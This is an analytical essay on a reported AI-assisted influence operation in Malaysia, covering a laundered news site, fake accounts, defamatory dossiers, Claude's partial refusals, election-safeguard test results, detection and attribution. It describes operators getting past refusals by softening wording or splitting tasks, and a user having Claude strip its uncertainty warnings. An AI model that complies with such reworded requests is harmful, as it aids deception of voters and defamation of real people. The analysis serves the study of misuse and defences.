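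After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles per day as it had during the busier part of the earlier period. The researchers chose that baseline because output had slumped in the two months before the switch, and comparing against the slump would have exaggerated the effect. They could not rule out that something else changed at the same time, such as the number of people working on the site. The operators also had the model score possible source articles for importance, presumably to help choose what to rewrite.

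The articles' subjects changed too. The researchers used a statistical model that treats each article as a mixture of 28 topics, and calculated the entropy of each mixture:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is topic *i*'s share of the article. Entropy is zero for an article about a single topic and rises as the article spreads more evenly over several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%. This means a typical article mixed more topics, but not necessarily that the site covered more of them. The change in sources is more direct evidence of a wider range. The operators had previously relied on a few highly partisan sites, but with a model to translate and add the desired tone, they could draw on Fox News and a variety of Russian state outlets. Coverage of guns and crime also increased, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

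To test persuasion, the researchers selected ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and surveyed 880 US adults. After reading, participants rated how much they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the website. The researchers took the agreement measure from *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), which found that GPT-3 could write highly persuasive propaganda from scratch.

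Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement compared with a baseline. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. The site's credibility differed by only about 0.01 between the two periods, on a scale from 0 to 1. The operators had more than doubled their output with no measurable loss of persuasiveness.

The survey result is probably a fair guide to what Claude could do for Malaysia Pulse, whose operators had much newer models than GPT-3, but a poor guide to the site's influence. The survey gave participants the articles, whereas a new website has to attract readers. The participants were also Americans reading about a foreign war rather than their own country's politics.

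The study also suggests how outsiders could check Anthropic's description of Malaysia Pulse. Searches for identical phrases stopped working once DC Weekly began to rewrite its articles, but Wack and colleagues could still often match them to the originals because the rewrites had the same facts, quotations and pictures and appeared on the same day. A researcher with copies of Malaysia Pulse's pages could compare them with Malaysian news sites in the same way, without access to Claude.

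Nobody appears to have published such a check. Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026) reports that BBS Bilisim denies taking part in the operation, knowing of it or approving it. That denial concerns who ran the site and does not address what it published.

### What source laundering does to a reader's judgement

Source laundering is republishing material in a way that hides its real origin, such as a state news agency. Even if the text is unchanged and every fact in it is true, hiding the origin changes the reader's reason for trusting it.

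International investigators concluded that Russian-backed separatists shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014. Cyfluence Research Center's *Digital influence vectors in Malaysia* (2026) describes a web page where Russia's embassy in Malaysia rejects this finding and sets out its own version. A Malaysian who reads a Sputnik article casting doubt on the investigation can allow for Russia's interest in the outcome. If the same article carried a Malaysian reporter's name, it would look like doubt from a country that lost its own citizens, and the reader would not know to allow for Russia's interest. There is no evidence that Malaysia Pulse published such an article.

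Laundering can also create false confirmation. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a news outlet is three times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One report should raise the reader's confidence to 75%. A second report from an independent outlet should raise it to 90%, because the odds go from 3:1 to 9:1. If the second outlet copied the first, the reader's confidence should stay at 75%, but a reader who doesn't know about the copying will raise it to 90%. Anthropic found this tactic in its case on Russian state media, where the same story appeared in a chain of outlets and so seemed to have independent support.

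How much the missing label matters depends on what readers think of the source. In a 2025 survey of Malaysians by the Cyfluence Research Center, which studies online influence campaigns, 61% of Chinese and Indian respondents and 46% of Bumiputera respondents believed that China uses social media for propaganda. Seeing the name Xinhua might well have made them wary. But in a second survey, by the Malaysian pollster Merdeka Center, 59% of respondents rated China's overall performance as good or very good, so many readers might have trusted the article even with its label.

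In the same Merdeka Center survey, 53.4% of respondents said they verify news before sharing it, ranging from 68% in the youngest group to 30.4% among people over 60. Those who check have a decent chance of discovering that a story came from elsewhere if the site kept the original wording, because searching for one sentence could lead them to the source. Anthropic says Claude rewrote the Malaysian stories but doesn't say whether it also rewrote the Russian and Chinese ones.

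### Did Russia or China direct the site?

Anthropic does not say whether either country directed, paid for or knew about Malaysia Pulse. In its case on the French agency, it says it found no evidence of direction by any government, but it does not say this in the Malaysian case.

The articles themselves are weak evidence of Russian involvement. DC Weekly, which did belong to a Russian operation, used Russian state media, but anyone who needs to fill a news site cheaply might do the same. State agencies publish many finished articles in English and are unlikely to complain when others spread them.

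China in particular had little need of the site. According to Cyfluence Research Center, China's messages already reach large parts of the Malaysian public openly. Eight Chinese state outlets, including Xinhua, have a combined 79 million followers on X and Instagram, though presumably most live outside Malaysia. The Chinese embassy runs separate Facebook pages in Chinese (about 149,000 followers), English (about 94,000) and Malay. Chinese-language newspapers in Malaysia often carry views favourable to Beijing, and China sponsors training for Malaysian journalists.

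Russia has a smaller audience. Its embassy's X account has been inactive for long periods, and some of its other channels publish mostly in Russian. But Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency, has cooperation agreements with Sputnik, TV BRICS and Rossiya Segodnya, the state group that owns Sputnik and RIA Novosti. The agreements cover content exchanges and training in Russia, so Russian material has an open route into an established Malaysian news organisation. That would be far more useful than a place on an unknown website.

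A government with an open route may also use hidden ones. The Cyfluence Research Center also found fake accounts that imitated local support for China. Earlier, RSIS's *Networks of Inauthentic News Sites* (2024) examined malaydaily.org, one of five sites that posed as independent outlets from Malaysia and other countries. It linked the sites' network to the Chinese company Shanghai Haixun. A Chinese or Russian role in Malaysia Pulse is therefore possible, but on the published evidence, easy filler is the simpler explanation.

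### The dossiers

Anthropic says the operators used the dossiers, which were separate from the news site, to make false accusations against an opposition politician and some civil-society groups. It doesn't name the targets or say what the allegations were, how many dossiers there were, or whether anyone outside the operation received one. Withholding the names avoids spreading the allegations further, but it also means the targets cannot publicly answer them and may not know they were targeted.

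Presenting false claims as intelligence makes missing evidence less suspicious, because readers expect intelligence reports, unlike newspaper articles, to withhold their sources. The format also suited the platform's cover. According to Anthropic, the platform presented itself as a provider of defensive cyber intelligence and tools against disinformation, a business that might plausibly write such reports.

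Anthropic says in its summary of the case that the operators had "entirely made up" the allegations. In its list of key findings, it makes the weaker claim that Claude's own research "could find no corroboration" for allegations against named individuals.

Saying that an allegation was made up requires stronger evidence than saying that a search found nothing to corroborate it. Claude would find no support for an invented bribe, but it might also find none for a real bribe that no newspaper or court had reported.

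Anthropic could read the operators' requests, so it may have proof that they fabricated the allegations, such as an instruction to invent a crime. In its case on the fake-news operation in Bangladesh, Anthropic quotes the operator as writing that "no one knows the news is fake", but it publishes nothing comparable for Malaysia. The two descriptions may also refer to partly different allegations, since one mentions a single politician and some organisations and the other mentions "named individuals". Fabrication is still the more likely explanation, because the same people ran invented reporters and a thousand invented X users, and Claude identified one dossier as material for political defamation. But the evidence Anthropic has published shows only that the allegations lacked support.

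Warnings that a language model adds about doubtful claims may not appear in the finished document. In the case on Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. Anthropic treats this as another form of laundering, which hides how uncertain a claim is instead of where it came from. Anthropic does not say whether the Malaysian operators did the same to their dossiers.

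It also does not say that Malaysia Pulse published the dossiers or reported their contents. The site could easily have reported a "leaked" dossier among its ordinary news, and the fake accounts could have shared the story. DC Weekly worked in much the same way. But a dossier can also do damage if someone passes it privately to a journalist, an official or a rival within the politician's own party, which outsiders would find much harder to detect than an article on a public website.

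## What did Claude do, what did it refuse, and how was the account caught?

According to Anthropic, Claude built the operators' system for targeting constituencies, engineered and helped run their network of fake accounts, rewrote news articles, and worked through successive versions of the dossiers.

Once Claude had written a dashboard, the operators could keep a copy and run it without Claude, but they needed a language model again for each new article. Malaysia Pulse depended on Claude to rewrite articles and on software to collect and publish them. Anthropic does not say whether Claude also wrote that software.

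Anthropic also does not say which model the operators used. Nearly all the misuse in its report involved three model families, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which range from small and cheap to large and capable. Each family has several versions. Anthropic names versions in the biology chapter, such as Sonnet 4 and Opus 5, but not for the Malaysian operation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the operators used one of its better-defended models or an old one.

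### What Claude refused

Anthropic says Claude refused or partly refused the operators' requests at several points, and gives two examples. In one, Claude identified a dossier as material for political defamation. In the other, it objected to language that openly evoked a psychological operation, a military term for an effort to influence how people think and behave. The operators then negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability.

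Anthropic does not say how many requests Claude refused, or whether the operators finished the dossier it objected to. Claude helped with dossiers, so it evidently did not refuse all of that work.

In both examples, something in the material revealed its purpose. Anthropic doesn't mention Claude refusing to write the account-management software, although it is hard to think of an innocent reason to hide a thousand accounts from X's detection systems. Claude may have refused some of that work too, since the two examples are not a full list. But Anthropic describes a similar pattern in its case on two Iranian security units, where Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but complied with many requests for surveillance software.

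Claude also refused inconsistently in other cases. It refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from another Iranian actor, but its safeguards were less consistent when the actor broke the work into smaller pieces. In a case involving Chinese security services, Claude first refused to produce a report on suppressing unrest. After further prompting, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in that case.

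### Why these requests are hard to stop

Claude has to judge a request mostly from the conversation it appears in, and much of what the operators needed looks ordinary. Marketing agencies use dashboards that count likes and views, political parties compile tables of marginal seats, and editors rewrite articles. The deception becomes obvious only when someone sees the pieces together, for instance when the rewritten article appears under a made-up reporter's name and a thousand fake accounts share it.

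Anthropic makes the same point about a Russian buyer of goods with military uses, whose requests for price quotes and tender documents each seemed routine. In a case involving fake dating apps, the instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-playing product, and no single exchange revealed the fraud.

The Malaysian platform also posed as a provider of tools against disinformation, which was a useful cover. People who really do that work study fake accounts, collect false stories and map which groups a campaign targets. Many of their requests would look like the operators', and Claude has no reliable way to check who is asking.

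Newer models still have this problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which assesses the safety and capabilities of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. No Fable or Mythos model was involved in the Malaysian case.

Anthropic has Claude refuse some doubtful requests and lets others through while looking for suspicious patterns across the whole account. If Claude refused more often, it would also turn away more campaigners, journalists and researchers with honest aims.

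### Anthropic's election rules and tests

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) appeared on 24 April, 16 days before the registration of Malaysia Pulse's domain. It summarises what the company's usage policy forbids around elections:

- running deceptive political campaigns
- creating fake digital content to influence political discourse
- committing voter fraud
- interfering with voting systems
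- spreading misleading information about voting processes

The fake news site and the fake accounts clearly break the first two rules. The voter profiles are less clear-cut because honest campaigns make them too. Under these rules, the problem is the deceptive campaign that the profiles served.

Anthropic also published test results for two models. The first test used 600 single requests about elections, half harmful (such as for election misinformation) and half legitimate (such as for campaign material). A model did well if it declined the harmful requests and helped with the legitimate ones. The second test simulated longer conversations in which someone tries, step by step, to get help with an influence operation.

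| Test | Sonnet 4.6: appropriate responses | Opus 4.7: appropriate responses |
|---|---|---|
| 600 single requests about elections | 99.8% | 100% |
| Simulated conversations about influence operations | 90% | 94% |

Sonnet 4.6 got about one request in 600 wrong on the first test and failed 10% of the time on the second. The second test is much closer to the Malaysian case, where the operators kept negotiating after Claude refused.

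A model that fails 10% of the time is a weak barrier against someone who can try again. If each conversation had an independent 10% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in *n* conversations would be 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes 50% at the seventh attempt. At Opus 4.7's 6% failure rate, it passes 50% at the twelfth. Real attempts are not independent, since a model might fail on the same request every time or never. Anthropic also doesn't say how harmful the failures were, and it says the models have extra monitoring once they are in public use. Even so, the scores suggest that refusals alone would not stop someone who keeps trying.

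A third test checked whether models could plan and run an influence campaign from start to finish without human prompting. With their safeguards on, Anthropic's newest models at the time refused nearly every task. With the safeguards off, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, and Anthropic judged that even those two would need substantial human direction. This fits the Malaysian case, where people chose the targets and argued with Claude over wording.

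Anthropic's examples of harmful requests from its election tests are all for text or tactics. A high score on such tests is weak evidence that a model would refuse to write a dashboard for fake accounts, which was a large part of what the Malaysian operators wanted.

Anthropic has since added a set of longer conversations about elections to its tests. When it released Opus 5, it reported that the model gave fewer failed and borderline responses in these conversations than Opus 4.8. In September it published the result of its influence-campaign test for a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards. The score fell in a range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to separate strong models from one another and its targets were simulated people. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz,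 2026), a review of the November assessment of the 5.2 models, shows that the assessment also covers influence campaigns.

Outside checks are rare. In October 2026, *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the news site Transformer had got Opus 4.6 to plan a social media campaign to discourage Americans from voting. One case cannot establish a failure rate, and Opus 4.6 is older than the Opus model that Anthropic scored in April. But people can misuse any model that is still available, even if it was not in the latest tests.

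### How Anthropic caught the account

Besides Claude's refusals, Anthropic's defences include classifiers, which are automated programs that scan conversations for signs of a violation, and a team that investigates suspected abuse. Anthropic says it found the Malaysian account through its "internal detections", so the first lead apparently came from its own systems rather than a tip.

That was the usual pattern, as Anthropic credits outsiders with the first lead in only two of the report's nine influence operations. Researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner pointed it to the operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI tipped it off about the one in Kenya. This does not show that Anthropic's detection is good in general, because nobody can count the operations it missed.

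Anthropic doesn't say what exposed the Malaysian operators, only that planning a campaign, choosing targets and writing material produce signals that its systems look for. More detail would help other operators avoid detection.

Anthropic removed the account and used the technical traces it had recovered to map the rest of the operation. It then published a list of these traces, which included web domains, server IP addresses, code repositories, fake accounts and the YouTube channel. A hosting firm, for instance, can use the list to check what else the same customer runs. The list becomes less useful over time because the operators can also read it and move to new domains and servers.

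Anthropic does not say how long the account was active before its removal. The news site's domain registration suggests that the operators were at work in May 2026, but they could have opened the account long before. Anthropic gives more detail about the timing of other cases, saying that it banned a surveillance company's account in June 2026 and that a group of Russian drone developers opened their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and started work in mid-May.

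Without those dates, it is hard to judge how well detection worked, but the available evidence suggests that it was not especially quick. By the time they lost the account, the operators had a working news site, dashboards and about a thousand fake accounts. Anthropic says it stopped the French agency's operation "early" but does not say this about the Malaysian one.

### What Anthropic and X can each see

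Anthropic can read material that never becomes public, such as drafts, code and the instructions behind them, while a social network sees only the finished post. Anthropic can also see what happens after a refusal. If a user removes the incriminating words from a request but still asks for the same thing, that is good evidence that the user understood the objection.

Unlike Anthropic, X can see how accounts log in, whom they follow and how real users respond to them. The table shows roughly what evidence each company has in the Malaysian case.

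| Evidence | Anthropic | X |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to Claude, including refused ones | Yes | No |
| Voter data and dossiers | Only what the operators showed Claude | Only what someone posted |
| The fake accounts' logins and connections | Only what appears in the operators' code and files | Yes |
| Whether the prime minister's million views arrived | No | Yes |
| Work done offline or with another company's AI | No | No |

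The last row could be missing a lot. In the Central African case, Anthropic concluded from reused templates that the operators did most of their planning before using Claude. Anthropic doesn't say whether the Malaysian operators also used other AI models.

How much Anthropic can see also depends on whether records are kept. In one of its biology cases, a reseller hid its customers' requests by reaching Claude through a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store what users write. Anthropic does not report anything similar in the Malaysian case, where it evidently had many records to read.

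### How much difference did Claude make?

Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm people who misuse AI cause with it than without it. It considers the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Anthropic gives this definition in its chapter on cyberattacks and does not publish an estimate of uplift for the Malaysian platform.

It does claim more broadly that AI let poorly resourced actors run influence operations far beyond their own means, and that some of the planning documents and databases it covers would otherwise have needed a staffed office. How well these claims apply to Malaysia depends on the task.

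The case that Claude saved the operators work is strongest for the news site, Malaysia Pulse. Rewriting every story several times by hand is slow, and DC Weekly more than doubled its daily output after it adopted a much older model. Claude very probably saved Malaysia Pulse a lot of work, but nobody can say how much without a count of articles.

The case that Claude made a difference is weaker for the fake accounts. Anyone can buy a thousand ready-made accounts for a few euros, and vendors sold fake engagement long before language models could write software. Claude may have made the accounts easier to manage or harder to detect, but Anthropic has not published evidence that they lasted longer than ordinary fake accounts.

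How much Claude helped with the voter profiles depends on who the operators were. Joining census tables to election results is routine for a programmer but hard for someone who can't program. If Anthropic is right that a technology company was behind the platform, the operators probably already had programmers, and Claude only saved them time. A political consultant working alone would have gained far more.

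Claude's help was probably least necessary for the dossiers, because anyone can invent an allegation and a language model mainly makes the document longer and more professional. Anthropic reached a similar view of the Kenyan operation, where the operator had decided on the political messages before using Claude, and Claude mainly added volume and an appearance of authenticity.

These are all savings in labour, but Anthropic defines uplift in terms of harm. An operation can produce ten times as much material and do no more damage if nobody reads it. To show uplift, Anthropic would need evidence that the platform harmed someone and a reasonable estimate of what the operators would have done without Claude. It has published neither. Claude plausibly made the platform cheaper and faster to build, but Anthropic has not shown that it made the platform more harmful.

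### What the ban could and could not stop

The ban cut off anything that needed new output from Claude. Rewriting for Malaysia Pulse and further work on the software would have stopped until the operators found a replacement. But the ban could not delete programs the operators had already saved, so the dashboards and the voter database may still work.

Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its account of a case in Mali, where a consultant used Claude to design a national phone-surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The finished system ran a different model on local computers, so banning the consultant stopped the design work but did not affect the system.

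Banned users can also come back. The reseller in the biology case regained access within days and had its software use another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. In Bangladesh, one man rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects him to try again. Anthropic does not say whether the Malaysian operators have returned.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the news site Axios that the company had seen actors move to open-source models when its safeguards or bans caused them too much friction. Anyone can download these models, also called open-weight models, and run them on their own computers. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* reports the remark in connection with state surveillance, so it is not evidence about what the Malaysian operators did.

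Switching models would probably have been easy for the news site, because rewriting short articles is simple work that GPT-3 did adequately for DC Weekly in 2023. Replacing Claude Code might have been harder, since a weaker model makes more mistakes in complicated software. But by then they had already built much of what they needed.

The ban was still worthwhile because it interrupted the work, and the investigation around it produced nearly everything the public knows about the platform. Interruptions also matter more to a business than to a government, because a firm with paying clients loses money while its product is broken. But the ban also left Anthropic unable to see what the operators do next. If they now run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company can read or refuse their requests. Any further activity would have to be discovered through the social networks, the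 published traces or someone who notices the copied articles.

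## Who ran the platform, and who were its clients?

The people who used the Claude account, the firm that sold access to the platform and the customers who paid for it could be three separate parties. Anthropic names only a seller, BBS Bilisim.

### Anthropic's claim about BBS Bilisim

Anthropic says that its investigation found "clear links" between the platform and BBS Bilisim, and that the company sold access to the platform. The sales claim is more serious because a company that sells access to a product presumably knows what the product does, while a link could be as slight as a shared server.

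Anthropic also quotes the operators' documentation, in which they advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". "Military-grade" has no fixed meaning for this kind of software, so it is little evidence of what the platform could do. But the phrase "political operations" conflicts with the platform's cover as a defensive tool against disinformation, which would have no need to run such operations. Anthropic does not say whether the document carried BBS Bilisim's name.

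Anthropic does not explain in the Malaysian case how it connected the platform to BBS Bilisim. It is more open about such links elsewhere in the report. Users in its Iranian propaganda case repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation with Claude, and some of their documents had official footers. The French agency's sites were registered from France within ten weeks and ran on shared infrastructure that led to a single operator account. For Malaysia, Anthropic does not say which of the technical traces it published, if any, lead to BBS Bilisim, or how confident it is in the connection, although it claims "high confidence" for part of its case on Russian state media.

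Outsiders have to take the link largely on trust. Anthropic may have good evidence that it prefers not to publish, because explaining how it identifies people would help others avoid being caught. Naming a private company also carries legal risk, which gives Anthropic a reason to check carefully first.

Press reports differ on whether anyone bought access. Koh wrote that BBS Bilisim "is selling" it. In Turkey, 12punto's *Anthropic'ten Türkiye bağlantılı seçim manipülasyonu iddiası* (2026) described a platform designed to offer paid political influence, which could be true of a product with no customers. Anthropic used the word "sold", which implies at least one sale, but gave no price, date or number of buyers. If Anthropic relied mainly on the marketing documents, they would show only that the product was for sale.

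### The company's denial

BBS Bilisim replied on 11 September, the day after Anthropic published, with a statement in Turkish on its LinkedIn page. According to Malaysiakini, the company denied any "involvement, knowledge, or approval" regarding the activities Anthropic described. It said an internal review was under way and would consider whether someone had used its name or digital assets without its knowledge. It also said people formerly associated with the company might be responsible.

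The company also promised that, once the review had produced "initial concrete findings", it would file a criminal complaint with the chief public prosecutor's office against those responsible for the activities. It mentioned other "necessary legal actions" but did not announce a lawsuit against Anthropic in the passages that Malaysiakini quotes.

It is unclear whether the company has finished the review or filed the complaint. A complaint might not be public, because Turkish criminal investigations are normally confidential until prosecutors bring charges. The company's promise to file was also conditional, so it would not have to file if the review found nothing.

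Anthropic is not known to have replied publicly to BBS Bilisim's denial or to the suggestion that someone else used the company's name. It has apparently not withdrawn the attribution. On 2 December, nearly three months after the denial, Anthropic's account of the case still named the company and did not mention that the company disputes the claim.

The denial is hard to test, because the company would probably have issued much the same statement whether it had sold the platform or someone had misused its name. The company could make its review more informative by publishing specific findings, such as who controlled the code repositories on Anthropic's list and whether that person had ever worked for the company.

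### Is "BBS Teknoloji" the same firm?

Some Turkish outlets reported the denial differently. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic'ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması* reported that the named Turkish company rejected the accusation and said it arose from a similarity of names. 12punto's headline attributed a denial to "BBS Teknoloji".

"BBS Teknoloji" may be short for BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri (roughly "BBS Information Technologies"), the full name 12punto used for the accused company in the article itself. But it would also be the natural Turkish form of BBS Technology, the English name used by a cybersecurity vendor that has advertised its products to companies in the Middle East and North Africa.

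The two names could belong to one business, related businesses or unrelated ones. According to Samanyolu Haber's *Türkiye bağlantılı şirketten Malezya seçimlerinde akıl almaz oyunlar* (2026), BBS Bilisim describes itself in its corporate information as providing cybersecurity to public institutions, banks, energy companies, airlines and telecommunications firms, among others. The overlap in their work makes a connection plausible, but many unrelated firms sell cybersecurity, and the available sources do not settle the question.

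How to read the denials depends on whether they came from one firm or two. In one, the firm blames a similarity of names, implying that Anthropic's accusation concerns someone else. The LinkedIn statement leaves open the possibility that the platform did use BBS Bilisim's name or assets, but without permission. If the same firm gave both explanations, it would need to say which one it means. If they came from two firms, BBS Teknoloji may have been mistaken for another company, but that would not clear BBS Bilisim.

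### Who used the Claude account?

Employees of BBS Bilisim are the most obvious candidates to have run the platform, if Anthropic is right about the sales. The account's user built dashboards, ran the fake accounts and sought a contract for the business, which sounds like a vendor's work. The platform's cover as a cyber intelligence provider also resembles BBS Bilisim's stated line of business.

Much of the same evidence would also fit a former employee or partner. Such a person would know the industry, might still control an old server or code repository, and could use the company's reputation to impress buyers. Technical traces would then lead to BBS Bilisim even though nobody there had approved the work. To rule this out, an investigator would need evidence that the company consented, such as an invoice, a contract or a payment into its bank account.

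A complete outsider could also have put the company's name on a brochure. That explanation is less convincing if the links Anthropic reported include servers or code that the company controlled, since those are harder for an outsider to use than a name. Readers can't tell how much weight to give the explanation without knowing what the links are.

A customer might also have used the account, but access to the platform did not necessarily include access to Claude. Someone who had bought a finished dashboard could set the number of views without asking Claude to write software. The programming done through the account therefore suggests that it belonged mainly to the people who made the product.

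Anthropic's description of the ban does little to identify who ran the platform. Anthropic says it acted against both the accounts and the organisations behind them in the French and Central African cases, but it mentions only an account in the Malaysian case. BBS Bilisim may have had no Claude account in its own name, or Anthropic may just have worded the cases differently.

### Views for the prime minister

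Of the three published clues to a client, the request for a million artificial views on Anwar Ibrahim's account has attracted the most attention. Anthropic describes it as "in support of" the prime minister, which leaves open who made it.

Anthropic reports that the operators' dashboard recorded figures "in the millions" for the account of a senior Malaysian government official. It does not name the official, who may or may not be Anwar. If the figures were real, the network had done substantial work for at least one person in government. But they came from the operators' own software, and Anthropic could not verify them. The operators could have made them up for a sales demonstration.

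12punto seems to have merged these two details when it wrote that Anthropic could not confirm the million views because the number came from the platform's records. Anthropic's warning about unverified figures applies to the dashboard's totals. Anthropic says it observed the request itself, so the request is better established than the results.

### Attacks on the opposition

The dossiers against an opposition politician and civil-society groups are weaker evidence of a client on the government's side than they may seem. Malaysia's opposition is divided, and a rival in the same party can gain more from a politician's disgrace than the government does. Civil-society groups also have enemies outside government, including companies and religious organisations.

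Identifying the targets would narrow the list of suspects. If the politician had been competing to lead a party, for example, the other contenders would have had a motive. Anthropic withheld the names, so outsiders cannot narrow the list this way.

Unlike the French agency's output, the known material favors one side, helping the prime minister and harming an opponent. The Malaysian platform might have had one client, or several with similar aims, but a couple of examples are too few to show either.

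### The contract sought from MCMC

Anthropic does not say what services the operators hoped to provide under the contract they "pursued" with MCMC, and it found no evidence that they won it. Samanyolu Haber notes that it is also unknown whether any talks took place or how far they went. "Pursued" could mean anything from an unsent draft proposal to a series of meetings.

MCMC deals with harmful online content, so it would have been a sensible customer for the platform's pretended product, a tool for detecting fake accounts or false stories. The company could have made an ordinary sales pitch without mentioning that it also produced them, leaving the regulator unaware of the rest of the business. Alternatively, someone might have offered MCMC covert political services, since Anthropic's brief description is consistent with either possibility.

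In the statement quoted by Haizan, MCMC denies taking part in any activities or dealings of the kind that Anthropic described. The denial seems to rule out a contract, but it may not cover an unsolicited email or a presentation, which MCMC might not regard as a "dealing". Records of approaches from vendors could show whether MCMC received either.

A successful bid would have made MCMC a client of the same seller, but possibly for a different service, so even that would not have shown that the regulator paid for the fake views or the dossiers.

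### Why a beneficiary need not be a client

A politician can benefit from an influence operation without ordering it, paying for it or knowing about it. A supporter may act alone, and a businessperson may hope to earn a favour. A campaign contractor who has promised more online attention may buy it without telling the campaign. An opponent could also order fake support hoping someone will expose it, though there is no evidence of that here.

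The price also rules out few possible clients. A million views cost about €64 wholesale, and even if the platform charged many times that, plenty of people could afford them without party or government money.

In two other operations in its report, Anthropic could not show that the party or government being supported was the client. A fake-news operation in Bangladesh consistently supported the Awami League, but Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or funded it. A French agency's network published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo that typically supported the country's government. Anthropic thought the work might reflect the interests of one or more customers with a stake in the country's conflict with Rwanda, but could not confirm who they were.

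### A client, a demonstration or an intermediary?

The clues fit at least three explanations. Someone may have paid for the work, the operators may have produced it to attract buyers, or a go-between may have ordered it for somebody else.

| Explanation | Views for the prime minister | Dossiers | Approach to MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying client | A supporter or ally ordered them | The client wanted to damage the targets | The seller was looking for more business |
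| Sales demonstration | The operators chose a famous name for a sample order | The operators made samples of the product | MCMC was one of the buyers they hoped to impress |
| Intermediary | A consultant ordered them for someone who may not have known | The consultant or the consultant's client chose the targets | The seller or the consultant was looking for another customer |

Anthropic said the company sold access, which most naturally means it had a paying client. That would also explain why someone chose to attack a particular politician and particular civil-society groups. Inventing allegations against real people is risky, and a seller has less reason to take that risk unpaid. But Anthropic mentions no invoice or payment, and the buyer of access may not have been the person who wanted the dossiers.

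The platform's unfinished state is consistent with a demonstration. Its YouTube channel had one video, its news site was only a few months old and its operators were still looking for a contract. A vendor that did not yet know which party would hire it would have good reason to profile all 222 constituencies. The prime minister's account would also be an obvious example to show Malaysian officials. But a thousand prepared accounts are more than a sales presentation needs, unless the operators wanted them ready for the first customer.

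An intermediary, such as a local political consultant or public relations firm, would help explain how a platform linked to Istanbul came to focus on race, religion and royalty in Malaysia. That focus does not prove there was an intermediary, because the operators could have read about Malaysian politics themselves or learned the basics from Claude. An intermediary would also suit a buyer who wanted to stay hidden.

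Suppose a donor pays a consultant for "digital outreach", the consultant buys access to the platform, and the operators receive an order for a million views. The donor's name might appear only in the consultant's records. Anthropic could read every message in the Claude account without learning who had paid. An investigator would have to trace the payment from the platform back through the consultant, probably with help from authorities in more than one country.

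These explanations can overlap. Operators might build a demonstration in May, show it to a consultant in June and have a paying client by July. A dated copy of the request for views would help tell them apart, particularly if it named a customer or came shortly before a sales meeting. On the published evidence, a paying client and a demonstration are both plausible, and either could have involved an intermediary.

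### Did Anthropic clear the prime minister?

The Turkish outlet Samanyolu Haber wrote on 11 September that Anthropic had stressed in its report that the person who requested the views was unidentified, and that no link had been established showing that Anwar, his office or the government ordered the operation. Another Turkish outlet, 12punto, wrote the same day that Anthropic had found no evidence that Anwar, his party or the government ordered it, and that the funder was unknown.

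Anthropic's report contained neither statement on 2 December. Anthropic may have removed them after publication, or the outlets may have had another source, such as a comment from the company. The outlets may also have presented the report's omissions as findings. Samanyolu Haber did something similar when it wrote that the operation's start date and intended election "could not be determined", although Anthropic does not discuss either point.

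The last explanation seems most likely. On 12 September, Koh quoted the beginning of the sentence about the request, and it matches the December wording. A neighbouring sentence could still have been removed, but only a copy of the report from 10 or 11 September could show whether it was. The two Turkish articles are very similar in places, so they may share a source and should not count as independent confirmation.

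If Anthropic had said that it looked for a link to Anwar and found none, that would be modest evidence in his favour, because Anthropic could read the operators' requests. The lack of such a statement is not evidence against him, since Anthropic may have looked and not reported the result, or may have had no means of finding out.

### What Anwar and the parties have said

Anwar's office does not appear to have commented publicly on the request. On 21 October, Wan Saiful Wan Jan, an opposition member of parliament from Perikatan Nasional, raised the matter in the Dewan Rakyat. *Amirudin dodges call for Anwar to address fake social media support allegations* (Sheik Mazrul, 2026) reported that Amirudin Shari, a vice-president of Anwar's People's Justice Party (PKR), declined to say whether the prime minister should respond. Amirudin said any explanation was for "the parties involved" to give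 and added, "I cannot explain that."

This was neither a denial nor an admission. Amirudin may not have known about the request, and a party official has little to gain by speaking for the prime minister on a subject he can't verify. Anwar could deny ordering the views himself, but that would not show whether a supporter or contractor had.

Other politicians have focused on finding the client. The youth wing of the Malaysian Chinese Association (MCA), a Barisan Nasional party, and other figures in the coalition called for a joint investigation, according to The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026). Four days later, Abd. Halim's *Siasat segera siapa biayai operasi politik AI* (2026) reported a call for the government to identify who had financed and directed the operation. Morden reported that, by 23 November, MCMC had no new information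 to advance its inquiry. No Malaysian authority had publicly identified a client by that date.

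## Did the operation reach or persuade anyone?

The published evidence does not show that the operation reached many real people or changed anyone's mind. Anthropic placed it in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, meaning it used several platforms but Anthropic found no evidence that it spread into authentic communities. This does not establish that nobody read the material, because Anthropic had only a limited view of what happened after publication.

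### The Breakout Scale

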